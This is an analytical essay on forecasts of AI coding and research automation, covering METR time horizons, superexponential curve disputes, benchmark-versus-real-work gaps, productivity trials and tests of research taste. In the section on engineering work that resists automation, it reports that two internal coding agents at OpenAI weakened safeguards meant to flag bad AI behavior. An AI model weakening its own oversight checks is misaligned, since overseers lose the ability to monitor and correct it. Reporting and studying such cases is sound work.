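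The required horizon has a different problem, which is that nobody has observed an AC. Jurkovic's requirement of a month and a half and Lifland's of ten years, both from April 2025, differ by a factor of 80, or a little over six doublings. At four months per doubling, that is a difference of about two years, from September 2028 to October 2030. One attraction of the method is that, if growth is exponential, people who disagree widely about the requirement can still reach fairly similar dates.

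### A forecast that was too low within two months

Extrapolating the trend for even one year is risky. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the best model's 50% horizon at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to 24 hours to allow for the faster recent trend, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

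By early March, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. She no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, projects that would have taken people weeks or months. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

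The figure reported in November, about a working week, lies between Cotra's two forecasts. It is well above the January median of 24 hours and roughly equal to the 80th percentile of 40. The comparison is rough because METR has since added more open-ended tasks, and a better model may still appear before the end of December. But going from 40 hours to 100 would take almost five months at the reported pace. Cotra probably gave too much weight in January to the slow trend since 2019, and may then have overcorrected in March after one impressive model.

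### The argument for faster and faster doublings

The calculated dates assume that every doubling takes the same time. Many forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, expect doublings to get faster, and whether they will is the biggest dispute about the trend.

One argument for expecting faster-than-exponential growth is that exponential growth never reaches infinity. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project wrote that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so the time horizon should eventually become infinite. For that to happen, growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point.

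This argument doesn't show when the change begins. The trend could stay exponential until horizons reach a century, well beyond any plausible requirement for AC. The horizon also may not have to become infinite, because METR measures how often AI succeeds, not whether it outperforms people. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so an AI could beat them at every length and still succeed on only half of all hundred-year projects, which would give it a 50% horizon of a hundred years. Lifland and Jurkovic had already conceded this point in their April 2025 forecast.

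Another argument is that long tasks need few skills that shorter ones don't. Todd argues that an AI that can plan a project of several weeks and correct its own mistakes should also manage one of several months. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be half as hard as going from one hour to one week, although both steps are between five and six doublings of task length.

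A reader of Todd's post replied that a junior developer who can build a major feature in a few weeks with little supervision isn't automatically as good as a senior developer at guiding a project with a million lines of code. That seems right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it may appear to, because people do become senior developers, usually within a decade. The question is how much harder that step is for AI than the earlier ones.

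Cotra has a more specific reason to expect a change at long horizons. People can divide long projects more easily than short ones. It's almost impossible to split the debugging of one failing test among several people, but a month-long project is easier to split, and teams nearly always divide work that would take one person years. If AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, or about two weeks of work, that might be enough for projects of any size, because some agents could plan the project, hand out the pieces and keep careful records while others did the work.

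Cotra doubts that this will fully work. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more planning and documentation than human teams would tolerate. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has suggested measuring the difficulty of large projects by how long a big team would need, instead of one person. By that measure, many year-long tasks would be much shorter, and the required horizon for AC might be weeks instead of years.

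METR's data offer a limited test of whether doublings get easier as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI and compared this with how long the task took people. Difficulty hardly increased between two and 30 minutes, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose by about the same amount with every doubling, so doublings didn't get easier in that range. They may still get easier for tasks of weeks or months, which METR's collection didn't include at the time.

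### The curve in *AI 2027*

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that pseudonym, published a long critique of the forecast behind *AI 2027*. It concentrated on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters hadn't published an equation for this, so titotal derived one:

horizon after time *t* = *H* × (1 − *at* / *T*)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − *a*))

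*H* is the horizon at the start, *T* is the first doubling time, and *a* is the reduction in doubling time with each doubling. With the forecasters' values of 15 minutes, 4.5 months and 10%, the curve is close to an exponential at first and then grows faster than one. The figures below leave out any speedup of research by AI.

| Time since early 2025 | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
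|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 months | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 months | 64 hours | 5 years |
| 40 months | 119 hours | 237 years |
| 45 months | 256 hours | Infinite |

After 45 months the formula stops giving meaningful numbers. It reaches infinity at *T* / *a*, which doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start. A Reddit user demonstrated this by running the forecasters' simulation with an initial horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, and the median was 2035.

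titotal acknowledged that an equation can be a good approximation for a few years even if it eventually breaks down. The more serious objection was that nothing in the data favored this particular curve. titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's 11 data points, and both fit almost perfectly. By 2030, task length reached infinity on one curve and only a few months on the other. The forecasters had also fixed the reduction at exactly 10% in every simulation, even though few other numbers in the model had a larger effect.

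titotal found that even the "exponential" runs accelerated, because the simulation assumed that AI would speed up research in all of them. Run backwards to 2022, the simulation implied that AI had already sped up progress far more than the 3% to 30% Jurkovic had estimated.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication and accepted several of its points. He withdrew an argument for superexponential growth based on companies releasing new models sooner after training them, because this would make recent growth look faster than it was. A revised model treated the 10% as uncertain. Lifland also confirmed that a widely shared graph of the forecast hadn't come from the simulation and agreed that it didn't represent the model well.

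That graph made the forecast look less accurate than it was. A reader in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, while the graph showed four hours by the end of that year. The reader took this as strong evidence against superexponential growth. Lifland and Kokotajlo's later grading confirmed that the graph was too optimistic, but typical runs of the simulation that matched the scenario's dates were almost exactly right.

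The forecasters didn't accept titotal's broader conclusion and said they preferred their other method, benchmarks and gaps, which relied less on the shape of the curve. titotal answered that one step of this method also extrapolated the time horizon, so it had a milder form of the same problem. titotal preferred METR's plain exponential because there were so few data points. The AI Futures Project still uses superexponential growth, though it now lets users of its model choose exponential or slower growth.

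### What the data show so far

The trend has clearly sped up since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. This could be the start of superexponential growth, or it could be a single shift from slower to faster exponential growth, for instance because companies began training models on long tasks with reinforcement learning.

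For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. Later results also weakly favor the exponential. The horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released about a year later, which is 3.6 doublings of about 3.3 months each. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, the next would have taken about 2.6 months, and later ones even less. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November shows no such acceleration. However, it is an average over many models, and METR had added tasks in the meantime, so a modest acceleration could easily have gone unnoticed.

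A modest acceleration would change the forecasts. If AC requires a one-year time horizon at 80% success and the first doubling takes four months, constant growth gives September 2029. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the date is May 2028. If each takes 10% more, perhaps because computing power grows more slowly, it is January 2032. For a ten-year horizon, the dates are October 2030, September 2028 and July 2035 respectively. The required horizon makes little difference only if each doubling is faster than the last.

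This is why changing one parameter of the AI Futures Model, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last, can move its date for AC from 2028 to 2049. In his METR note, Kwa, first author on the paper that introduced time horizons, suspected that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine that parameter precisely.

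## Whether test results carry over to real engineering work

AI could complete increasingly long test tasks and still be far from replacing engineers if the tests leave out the hardest parts of the job. Few people dispute that real work is harder than a benchmark, but forecasters disagree about how much harder it is and whether the gap is closing. Redwood Research estimated that AI's time horizon on typical internal tasks at AI companies is one-third to one-half as long as on METR's tests. In some of Naam's comparisons, the difference is more than 100-fold.

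### What benchmark tasks leave out

SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software bugs, shows how a benchmark simplifies engineering work. As Epoch AI explains, the model gets the code from before the bug was fixed and a written description of the problem. It then writes a change to the code, called a patch. A program grades the patch, without anyone reading it, by checking that the tests for the bug now pass and that the tests that passed before still do.

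Suppose a researcher tells an engineer that training runs have become slow to start. The engineer has to find out which runs, and how much the delay matters compared with other work. The cause may be a storage system that another team owns and plans to replace next month. The best solution might be a small temporary fix that the other team agrees to and can easily delete. A benchmark task based on this episode would probably contain the slow code and a speed test. It would leave out the vague request and the other team and its plans, and it would not test whether anyone could maintain the result.

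Benchmarks can also make AI look worse than it is. OpenAI points out that the bug reports in open-source projects were part of long conversations between people, so the description, the accepted fix and the tests don't always match. Some tests check for one particular fix and reject other correct solutions. A human engineer could ask what an unclear description meant, but the model has to guess. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed.

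### Code that passes the tests but fails review

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, care about more than whether the tests pass. For a study published in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR scored the AI models relative to that figure.

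Even with this adjustment, the share of tasks on which maintainers would accept the AI's patch was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge into the project. Some didn't fix the bug properly or broke other code. Others worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

Newer models' mistakes were less serious. Maintainers would have accepted barely more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where the older model's patches had failed the tests, the newer model's failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. The benchmark score rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' approval rate, which suggests a growing gap, though METR considers this evidence weak. The difference mostly disappears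 when only models that held the record at release are compared, and in one of the three projects the gap seemed to shrink.

The study probably understates what agents can do with some feedback. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after the maintainer's comments, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was also more than a year old by December 2026. But the bugs were small, with human fixes that changed about 17 lines on average, so we can't infer much from the results about the large changes that worried FutureSearch.

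It is unclear how much code quality matters for an Automated Coder (AC). If no human engineers remain, the code's style doesn't have to suit them. But agents still have to build on earlier agents' code, and a patch that breaks something else unnoticed causes problems whether humans or agents work on the code. METR expects that maintainers' standards may change as agents write and review more code.

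### Trials with human developers

Another way to find out whether AI is useful in real work is to time people with and without it, as METR did in a randomized trial published in July 2025, using data from February to June. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) notes that they believed AI was speeding them up. The best models could already fix 40% to 52% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified on their own, so the benchmark was a poor guide to how useful the models were to these developers.

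That result is now out of date. METR began a new trial in August 2025, when many developers had started to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial, had a median of ten years' experience. They listed more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one.

METR reported in February 2026 that the ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from no effect, since the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

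METR thinks both figures are too low, partly because keen AI users declined to take part. Also, between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

A few missing tasks like that can hide most of the speedup. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the time from 38 hours to about 19, a speedup of 2x. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured speedup is 1.05x.

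A reanalysis of the data partly supports this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found that AI reduced task time by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted a substantial saving. The developers could apparently tell which tasks AI would help with, so AI would probably have produced larger savings on the tasks they held back than on the ones they submitted.

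METR also had trouble measuring time, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. The trial also did not directly test full automation. A developer who has to correct every mistake an agent makes may still finish sooner with the agent's help, but an AC would have to work without a developer.

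### How often OpenAI's agents finish real research tasks

The AI companies have more direct evidence, because they can see what happens when their own staff hand work to agents. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how often agents finish such tasks without anyone stepping in. The success rates in the table come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The horizons are rough estimates from those rates, using the same kind of curve as METR and treating the tasks as taking about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

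| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's internal work doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months reported for tests in November. The 80% horizon hardly changed, but this result is less reliable because it describes tasks about a tenth as long as the shorter ones in the data.

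These rates aren't directly comparable with benchmark scores. According to OpenAI's September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and the task lengths were estimates of how long a person would need. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The November comparison uses an updated version of this method.

The 35% figure counts only tasks that agents finished without help, which is a strict standard. In OpenAI's earlier data, people stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If that was still true in October, agents finished over 70% of those tasks when the ones where people helped are included. The real figure is probably lower, since agents had become better at working alone, but many of the tasks counted as failures may have needed only a short correction.

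Success also depends on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for users). Task length may explain part of this difference, if serving tasks typically take longer than checks on training runs.

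OpenAI's agents seem to be especially good at technical support. The company said in its September report that several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but that fewer people came in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. But in interviews for the November report, researchers complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgment from the agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026).

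The figures are hard to interpret mainly because researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices change as agents improve. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the share of individual Codex users who had asked for at least one task that would take a human more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. People may also delegate harder tasks of the same length.

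Suppose agents succeed on 50% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, and 80% of the tasks people delegate are routine. The overall success rate is 42%. If agents then improve by 20 percentage points on both kinds of task, to 70% and 30%, but people respond by making 60% of their requests difficult, the overall rate rises by only four points, to 46%.

The success rate can also rise without any improvement in the agents, if researchers learn which tasks agents are good at and stop giving them the rest. OpenAI warned that its figures don't separate these effects from real improvement. The figures show that researchers get twice as many successes from the two-to-four-hour tasks they now choose to delegate, but not how fast the agents improved.

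### Is the real horizon 33 times shorter?

Naam argues against the benchmark forecasts by comparing time horizons. He converted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into the time horizons they should have on METR's tests, then compared these with the horizons he calculated from the companies' own figures. At 80% success, the horizon implied by the benchmarks was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027* predicted horizons 111 and 114 times as long.

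Google's figures come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes how the company built and tested the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists its latest update as 13 October 2026.

Naam also converted the leading models' ECI scores into a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table above, so it seems to be a fair reading of the data. But the ratio of 133 is four times the ratio of 33, apparently because it compares OpenAI's internal results with the best model available instead of the matching one. The ratio of 33 is the better measure of how much performance AI loses between a test and real work.

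Even the ratio of 33 depends on a horizon that nobody measured. If OpenAI's internal horizon is 12 minutes in both comparisons, the matching horizon on METR's tests would be about 6.6 hours. Such conversions can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Todd's similar conversion gave six hours when the longest 80% horizon METR had measured was about three hours.

Some of the tasks that researchers delegate may also be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to speed up code that already runs as fast as the chip allows. METR tries to avoid such tasks, but they are a normal part of research. They make an 80% success rate much harder to reach, because if 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others. The next table applies the earlier calculation to OpenAI's October figures, but counts only the possible tasks.

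| Share of delegated tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 33 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 1.3 hours |

Impossible tasks could also explain why the 80% horizon appears to have stalled. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But if 15% of tasks were impossible throughout, the horizon almost doubled, from 17 minutes in March to 33 in October. Naam replies to this objection in an addendum, but OpenAI would have to count the impossible tasks to settle it.

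Task length may mean different things in the two datasets. METR's times come from professionals who hadn't seen the code before. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know their own project, the same task will look much shorter. Random errors in the estimates also put some long tasks among the short ones and vice versa. This makes success seem to depend less on length than it does, so the calculated 80% horizon is too short.

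If the conversion from ECI is too high by a factor of two, impossible tasks account for another factor of two, and an outsider would need three times as long as OpenAI's researchers, the ratio falls from 33 to about three, close to Redwood Research's estimate. All three corrections are guesses, though, and others would make the ratio larger. Researchers probably don't delegate tasks they expect agents to fail, and the tasks with uncertain outcomes, which OpenAI's September analysis left out, were probably messier than average.

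Reliability doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap between test results and internal work. The gap is also large at 50% success, where the task length reported for GPT-6 Astra is a working week, 18 times the 2.2 hours on OpenAI's internal work. Agents do worse on OpenAI's tasks than on METR's tasks of the same length, but each doubling of length cuts the odds of success by a little more than a third in OpenAI's October figures, about as much as for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tests.

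A constant gap changes a forecast less than its size suggests. If horizons double every four months, a ratio of 33 delays a given level of real-world ability by about 20 months, and a ratio of three by about six. Some forecasters have already allowed for the gap. Lifland's April 2025 requirement of ten years on METR's scale stood for real tasks of six months, a ratio of 20. Applying Naam's ratio on top of Lifland's requirement would count the same problem twice.

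Extrapolating directly from the internal data also gives a date. Going from Naam's 12 minutes in October 2026 to six months of real work takes a little over 12 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI would get there in late 2030, and if each takes five, in late 2031. Those dates fit the middle group of forecasts much better than the 2027 forecasts. But if the 80% horizon is growing as slowly as the simplest reading of OpenAI's figures suggests, even the mid-2030s would be too early. The growth rate is therefore the more important part of Naam's argument, but the evidence for it is weaker.

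### Engineering work that still resists automation

Tasks with low success rates today won't necessarily stay hard for AI. Code for inference and serving has the lowest success rate reported from OpenAI, at 25%, perhaps because it has to run fast on particular chips and some faults appear only when many people use the system at once. But a computer can measure the code's speed and check its output, so companies can train agents on this kind of work, and AI may improve at it faster than the current rate suggests.

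Keeping a large codebase in good order looks harder to automate. Patches that passed every test still failed review for quality. The progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that companies can train agents to satisfy reviewers, but finding out whether the reviewers were right takes much longer, because bad design decisions may come to light only months later.

Agents also do badly when they have to decide what the software should do. In METR's November 2026 update, models had to design new tests of AI abilities. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Writing the code for such a test is now fairly routine, but the designer also has to know what is worth measuring and how a model might cheat. Engineers face similar, though usually milder, problems whenever they turn a vague request into a specification.

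People also still approve important changes. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The engineer's part takes little technical skill, but companies have good reasons to keep it, and may still need someone to check changes even when an agent can do all the coding. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened the safeguards meant to flag bad behavior by AI.

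An AC would need to do only some of these kinds of work. If a company lost its software engineers, its researchers could still explain what they wanted and approve the changes, though this would take some of their time. They would have much more trouble fixing a codebase that agents had made too tangled to extend.

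## Research ideas and judgment as the last tasks to be automated

Even when agents write all of a company's code, someone has to decide what they should build and whether to believe the results. The time between an Automated Coder (AC) and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) depends largely on how soon AI learns to make those decisions well. Many forecasters expect them to be the last part of AI research that people do better than AI. In 2026, AI began to beat experts at choosing experiments for a well-defined goal but failed when researchers gave it an open question.

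### Which steps need judgment

Suppose a company's coding agent keeps repeating its mistakes on long tasks, and a research team tries to fix this. The table shows the project from start to finish.

| Step | In this project | Research taste needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Deciding that repeated mistakes matter more than, say, slow training | A lot |
| Proposing ideas | Training the agent on explanations of its own failures | A lot |
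| Designing experiments | Trying the idea on a small model first, next to an unchanged copy | A lot |
| Writing the code | Changing the training program | Little |
| Running the experiment | Starting the run and fixing crashes | Little, except to stop a hopeless run early |
| Interpreting the results | Deciding whether a 2% improvement is real or luck | A lot |
| Deciding what to scale | Using the method in the next large training run | A lot, and mistakes are very expensive |

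In practice a team repeats the middle steps many times, and a strange result may change the question. But the table roughly matches how OpenAI described its own work in September 2026. Agents carried out well-defined research tasks, while people set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up.

### Whether companies can train AI to have taste

Research decisions are much harder to grade than code. A company that picks the wrong problem may not find out for months. A failed experiment is ambiguous, because the idea may have been bad, the code may have had a bug, or the model may have been too small for the idea to work. There are also few examples to learn from, because a leading company makes only a handful of decisions about what goes into its next large training run and keeps most of the reasons secret.

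Small experiments avoid some of these problems, because a computer can score them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on research problems that take up to 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip, and valued the chip's time at $2.50 an hour. At that price, 100,000 attempts of 40 hours each would cost $10 million, which a leading AI company can easily afford for training. If each attempt needed a thousand chips for a week, the same $10 million would pay for only about 24. Companies can therefore train taste on small problems, but it may not carry over to large ones.

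AI reviewers could provide another training signal. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote research papers and revised them using AI reviews. Across fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it found many of the faults that human experts later found. If AI can recognize good research before it can produce any, a company could use the reviewer's verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning. But all the drafts were bad, so the reviewer might reject good papers too, and a more lenient outside tool had recommended accepting early drafts.

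Models have also read far more research than any person, which should help them guess what will work. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments and earlier results from the same project, and asked them to predict each score. The best models' errors were about halfway between those of a naive guess (that the score won't change) and the minimum that random variation allows. On the current trend, models will close 90% of that gap by October 2030, which is slow compared with most other trends in AI.

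More computing power may also improve a model's research taste somewhat. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run. It became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, at 53% higher cost, though the sample was too small to rule out no gain.

The argument that research taste is hard to train is therefore strongest for choosing problems and deciding what to scale up, where feedback is slowest, and much weaker for designing and interpreting small experiments.

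### Taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model treats these kinds of research taste as a single quantity, the amount of progress a company gains from each experiment.

The forecasters make two guesses about research judgment. The first is how many times better the best researcher at a leading company is than the median researcher. In August 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project both used a multiplier of 4, and Halstead used 4.35. The second is a slope, which sets how fast AI moves up that range as its general ability grows. Lifland's median was 2.3, Halstead's 2.69 and Kokotajlo's 3. Lifland had raised his slope from 2.1 and his multiplier from 3.7 because of early results from the *TasteVal* tests.

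Suppose the median researcher needs 40 experiments to find a way to cut training costs by 10%. With a multiplier of 4, the best researcher needs ten. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that, with Kokotajlo's numbers, AI's taste doubles for about every 8 points it gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index was rising by 15 points a year in the August model, so each doubling takes a little over six months. An AI that starts level with the median researcher would need 20 experiments after six months and ten after 13 months, when it would have the taste of a SAR. If the time is inversely proportional to the slope, reaching that level would take about 17 months with Lifland's slope of 2.3.

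In November, Lifland and colleagues used a simplified version of this calculation to extrapolate taste linearly. It put the arrival of a SAR in July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty about the parameters.

The extrapolation assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace, which METR had estimated at about twice the historical rate for Anthropic. It leaves out any further speedup as AI takes over more of the research. The extrapolation is conservative if AI is causing the acceleration, but too optimistic if the recent pace has a temporary cause.

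It also needs a starting point, and nobody has measured AI's taste on the scale the model uses. The group's filtered simulation, which produced the February 2027 forecast, typically put AI's taste level with the median researcher's in September 2026. The linear extrapolation usually starts lower.

If progress at twice the old rate means 30 ECI points a year, a rough calculation with Kokotajlo's numbers has AI's research taste doubling about every three months. The table shows when AI would match the best researcher, depending on where it starts.

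| AI's taste in September 2026, compared with the median researcher | Doublings needed | AI matches the best researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | Late March 2027 |
| Half | 3 | July 2027 |
| A quarter | 4 | October 2027 |

Misjudging AI's current research taste by a factor of two changes the date by only about three months. But at the old pace of 15 points a year, an AI that started at half the median researcher's level would need until spring 2028. The calculation also depends on treating taste as one skill. If AI gets better at choosing experiments much faster than at choosing problems, an average of the two would be a poor guide to when a company could do without human researchers.

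### AI now beats experts at choosing experiments for a fixed goal

Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research wanted to measure taste separately from coding. They had Claude Opus 4.8 write and run all the code, and changed only who directed it. The director, either a person or the model under test, described each experiment in words, read the report and chose the next one. The coding agent didn't know whether a person or an AI was giving the instructions.

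In an example task that wasn't used in the test, the director has to choose 500 million tokens of text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages, to train a small language model. All nine languages count equally toward the score, but the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. If each language got an equal share of the training text, the model would see all the Zulu text between four and five times. The director has to find out whether this much repetition helps, which web pages are junk, and how much a language with little text benefits from the others.

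The real test had eight such tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting the results. The best attempt became the human baseline. People and models had the same budget of 40 hours on one chip. After each submission they saw a score on one set of data, but their final result depended on a hidden set.

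The main measure is efficiency. If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's efficiency is 2x. In August, the AI Futures Project reported preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched the experts. In the full study in October, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3x (95% confidence interval 1.15x to 4.37x). An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including salary.

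The models' efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Since December, it had doubled with about every 4.6-point rise in ECI, much faster than the 8 points implied by Kokotajlo's numbers. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate into Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. But the confidence interval for the new rate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, so Kokotajlo's guess could still be right.

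Progress was slower on another measure from the same test. The models' final scores relative to the experts', regardless of how much chip time they used, doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Recent models reach an expert's result much sooner than older ones did, but they haven't improved as much at surpassing it. Efficiency is closer to the AI Futures Model's concept of taste, but a company that wants AI to find things its own researchers would miss also needs better final results.

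Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 compare 540 of the models' submissions with the published literature, and none had a component that was new. Most tuned a known recipe or combined known methods, and some changed one of the methods. Another 1,600 or so experiments from the models' best attempts also had no new components. The experts' submissions had none either, and 72% of them combined known methods, so these results don't show that people are more inventive.

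The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether it got the same result.

### AI still fails at inventing methods and answering open questions

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave models a goal that had already led researchers to a new idea. That idea was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, to invent a method that would beat an existing baseline by as much as SDPO had. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet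 access.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Sol seems to have got its gain by copying methods it had already learned. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method, apparently from memory. Fable 5.1 tried the method but dropped it after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also fell short in a separate test in which it could read the paper. Getting a known idea to work may therefore be harder for AI than the usual distinction between ideas and coding suggests.

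Kirgis and colleagues set a more open task, with no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table differ from the data a model learned from. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional chip time to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

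The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. Both authors thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own first approaches, but they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

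The agents went wrong after their first ideas ran into trouble. On the persona question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the other question, the agent tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data and, when none worked, concluded that no such signal existed, which the author called "a huge leap". When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They also left more than half of their usage budget unused.

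A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software produced most of the same failures, but this agent used up its budget in just over two days. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Still, they describe the papers as unambiguously poor and have released the reviews so that others can check.

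### Why these results don't contradict each other

Improvements in newer models alone can't explain the difference between the results. Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, roughly matched the best experts in the *TasteVal* test, at 0.84x (with a wide interval from 0.45x to 1.78x). It did about as well when it wrote the code itself.

The tasks were very different, however, and so were the human results that the researchers used for comparison.

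| | *TasteVal* | Epoch AI | Unpublished papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI received | A goal and a score for each submission | A goal and a way to measure it | A research question |
| The AI had to produce | The best score it could | A new training method | A paper good enough for a top conference |
| Comparison | The best of a few experts with the same chip time | A successful published method | The standards of experts who had spent months on the question |
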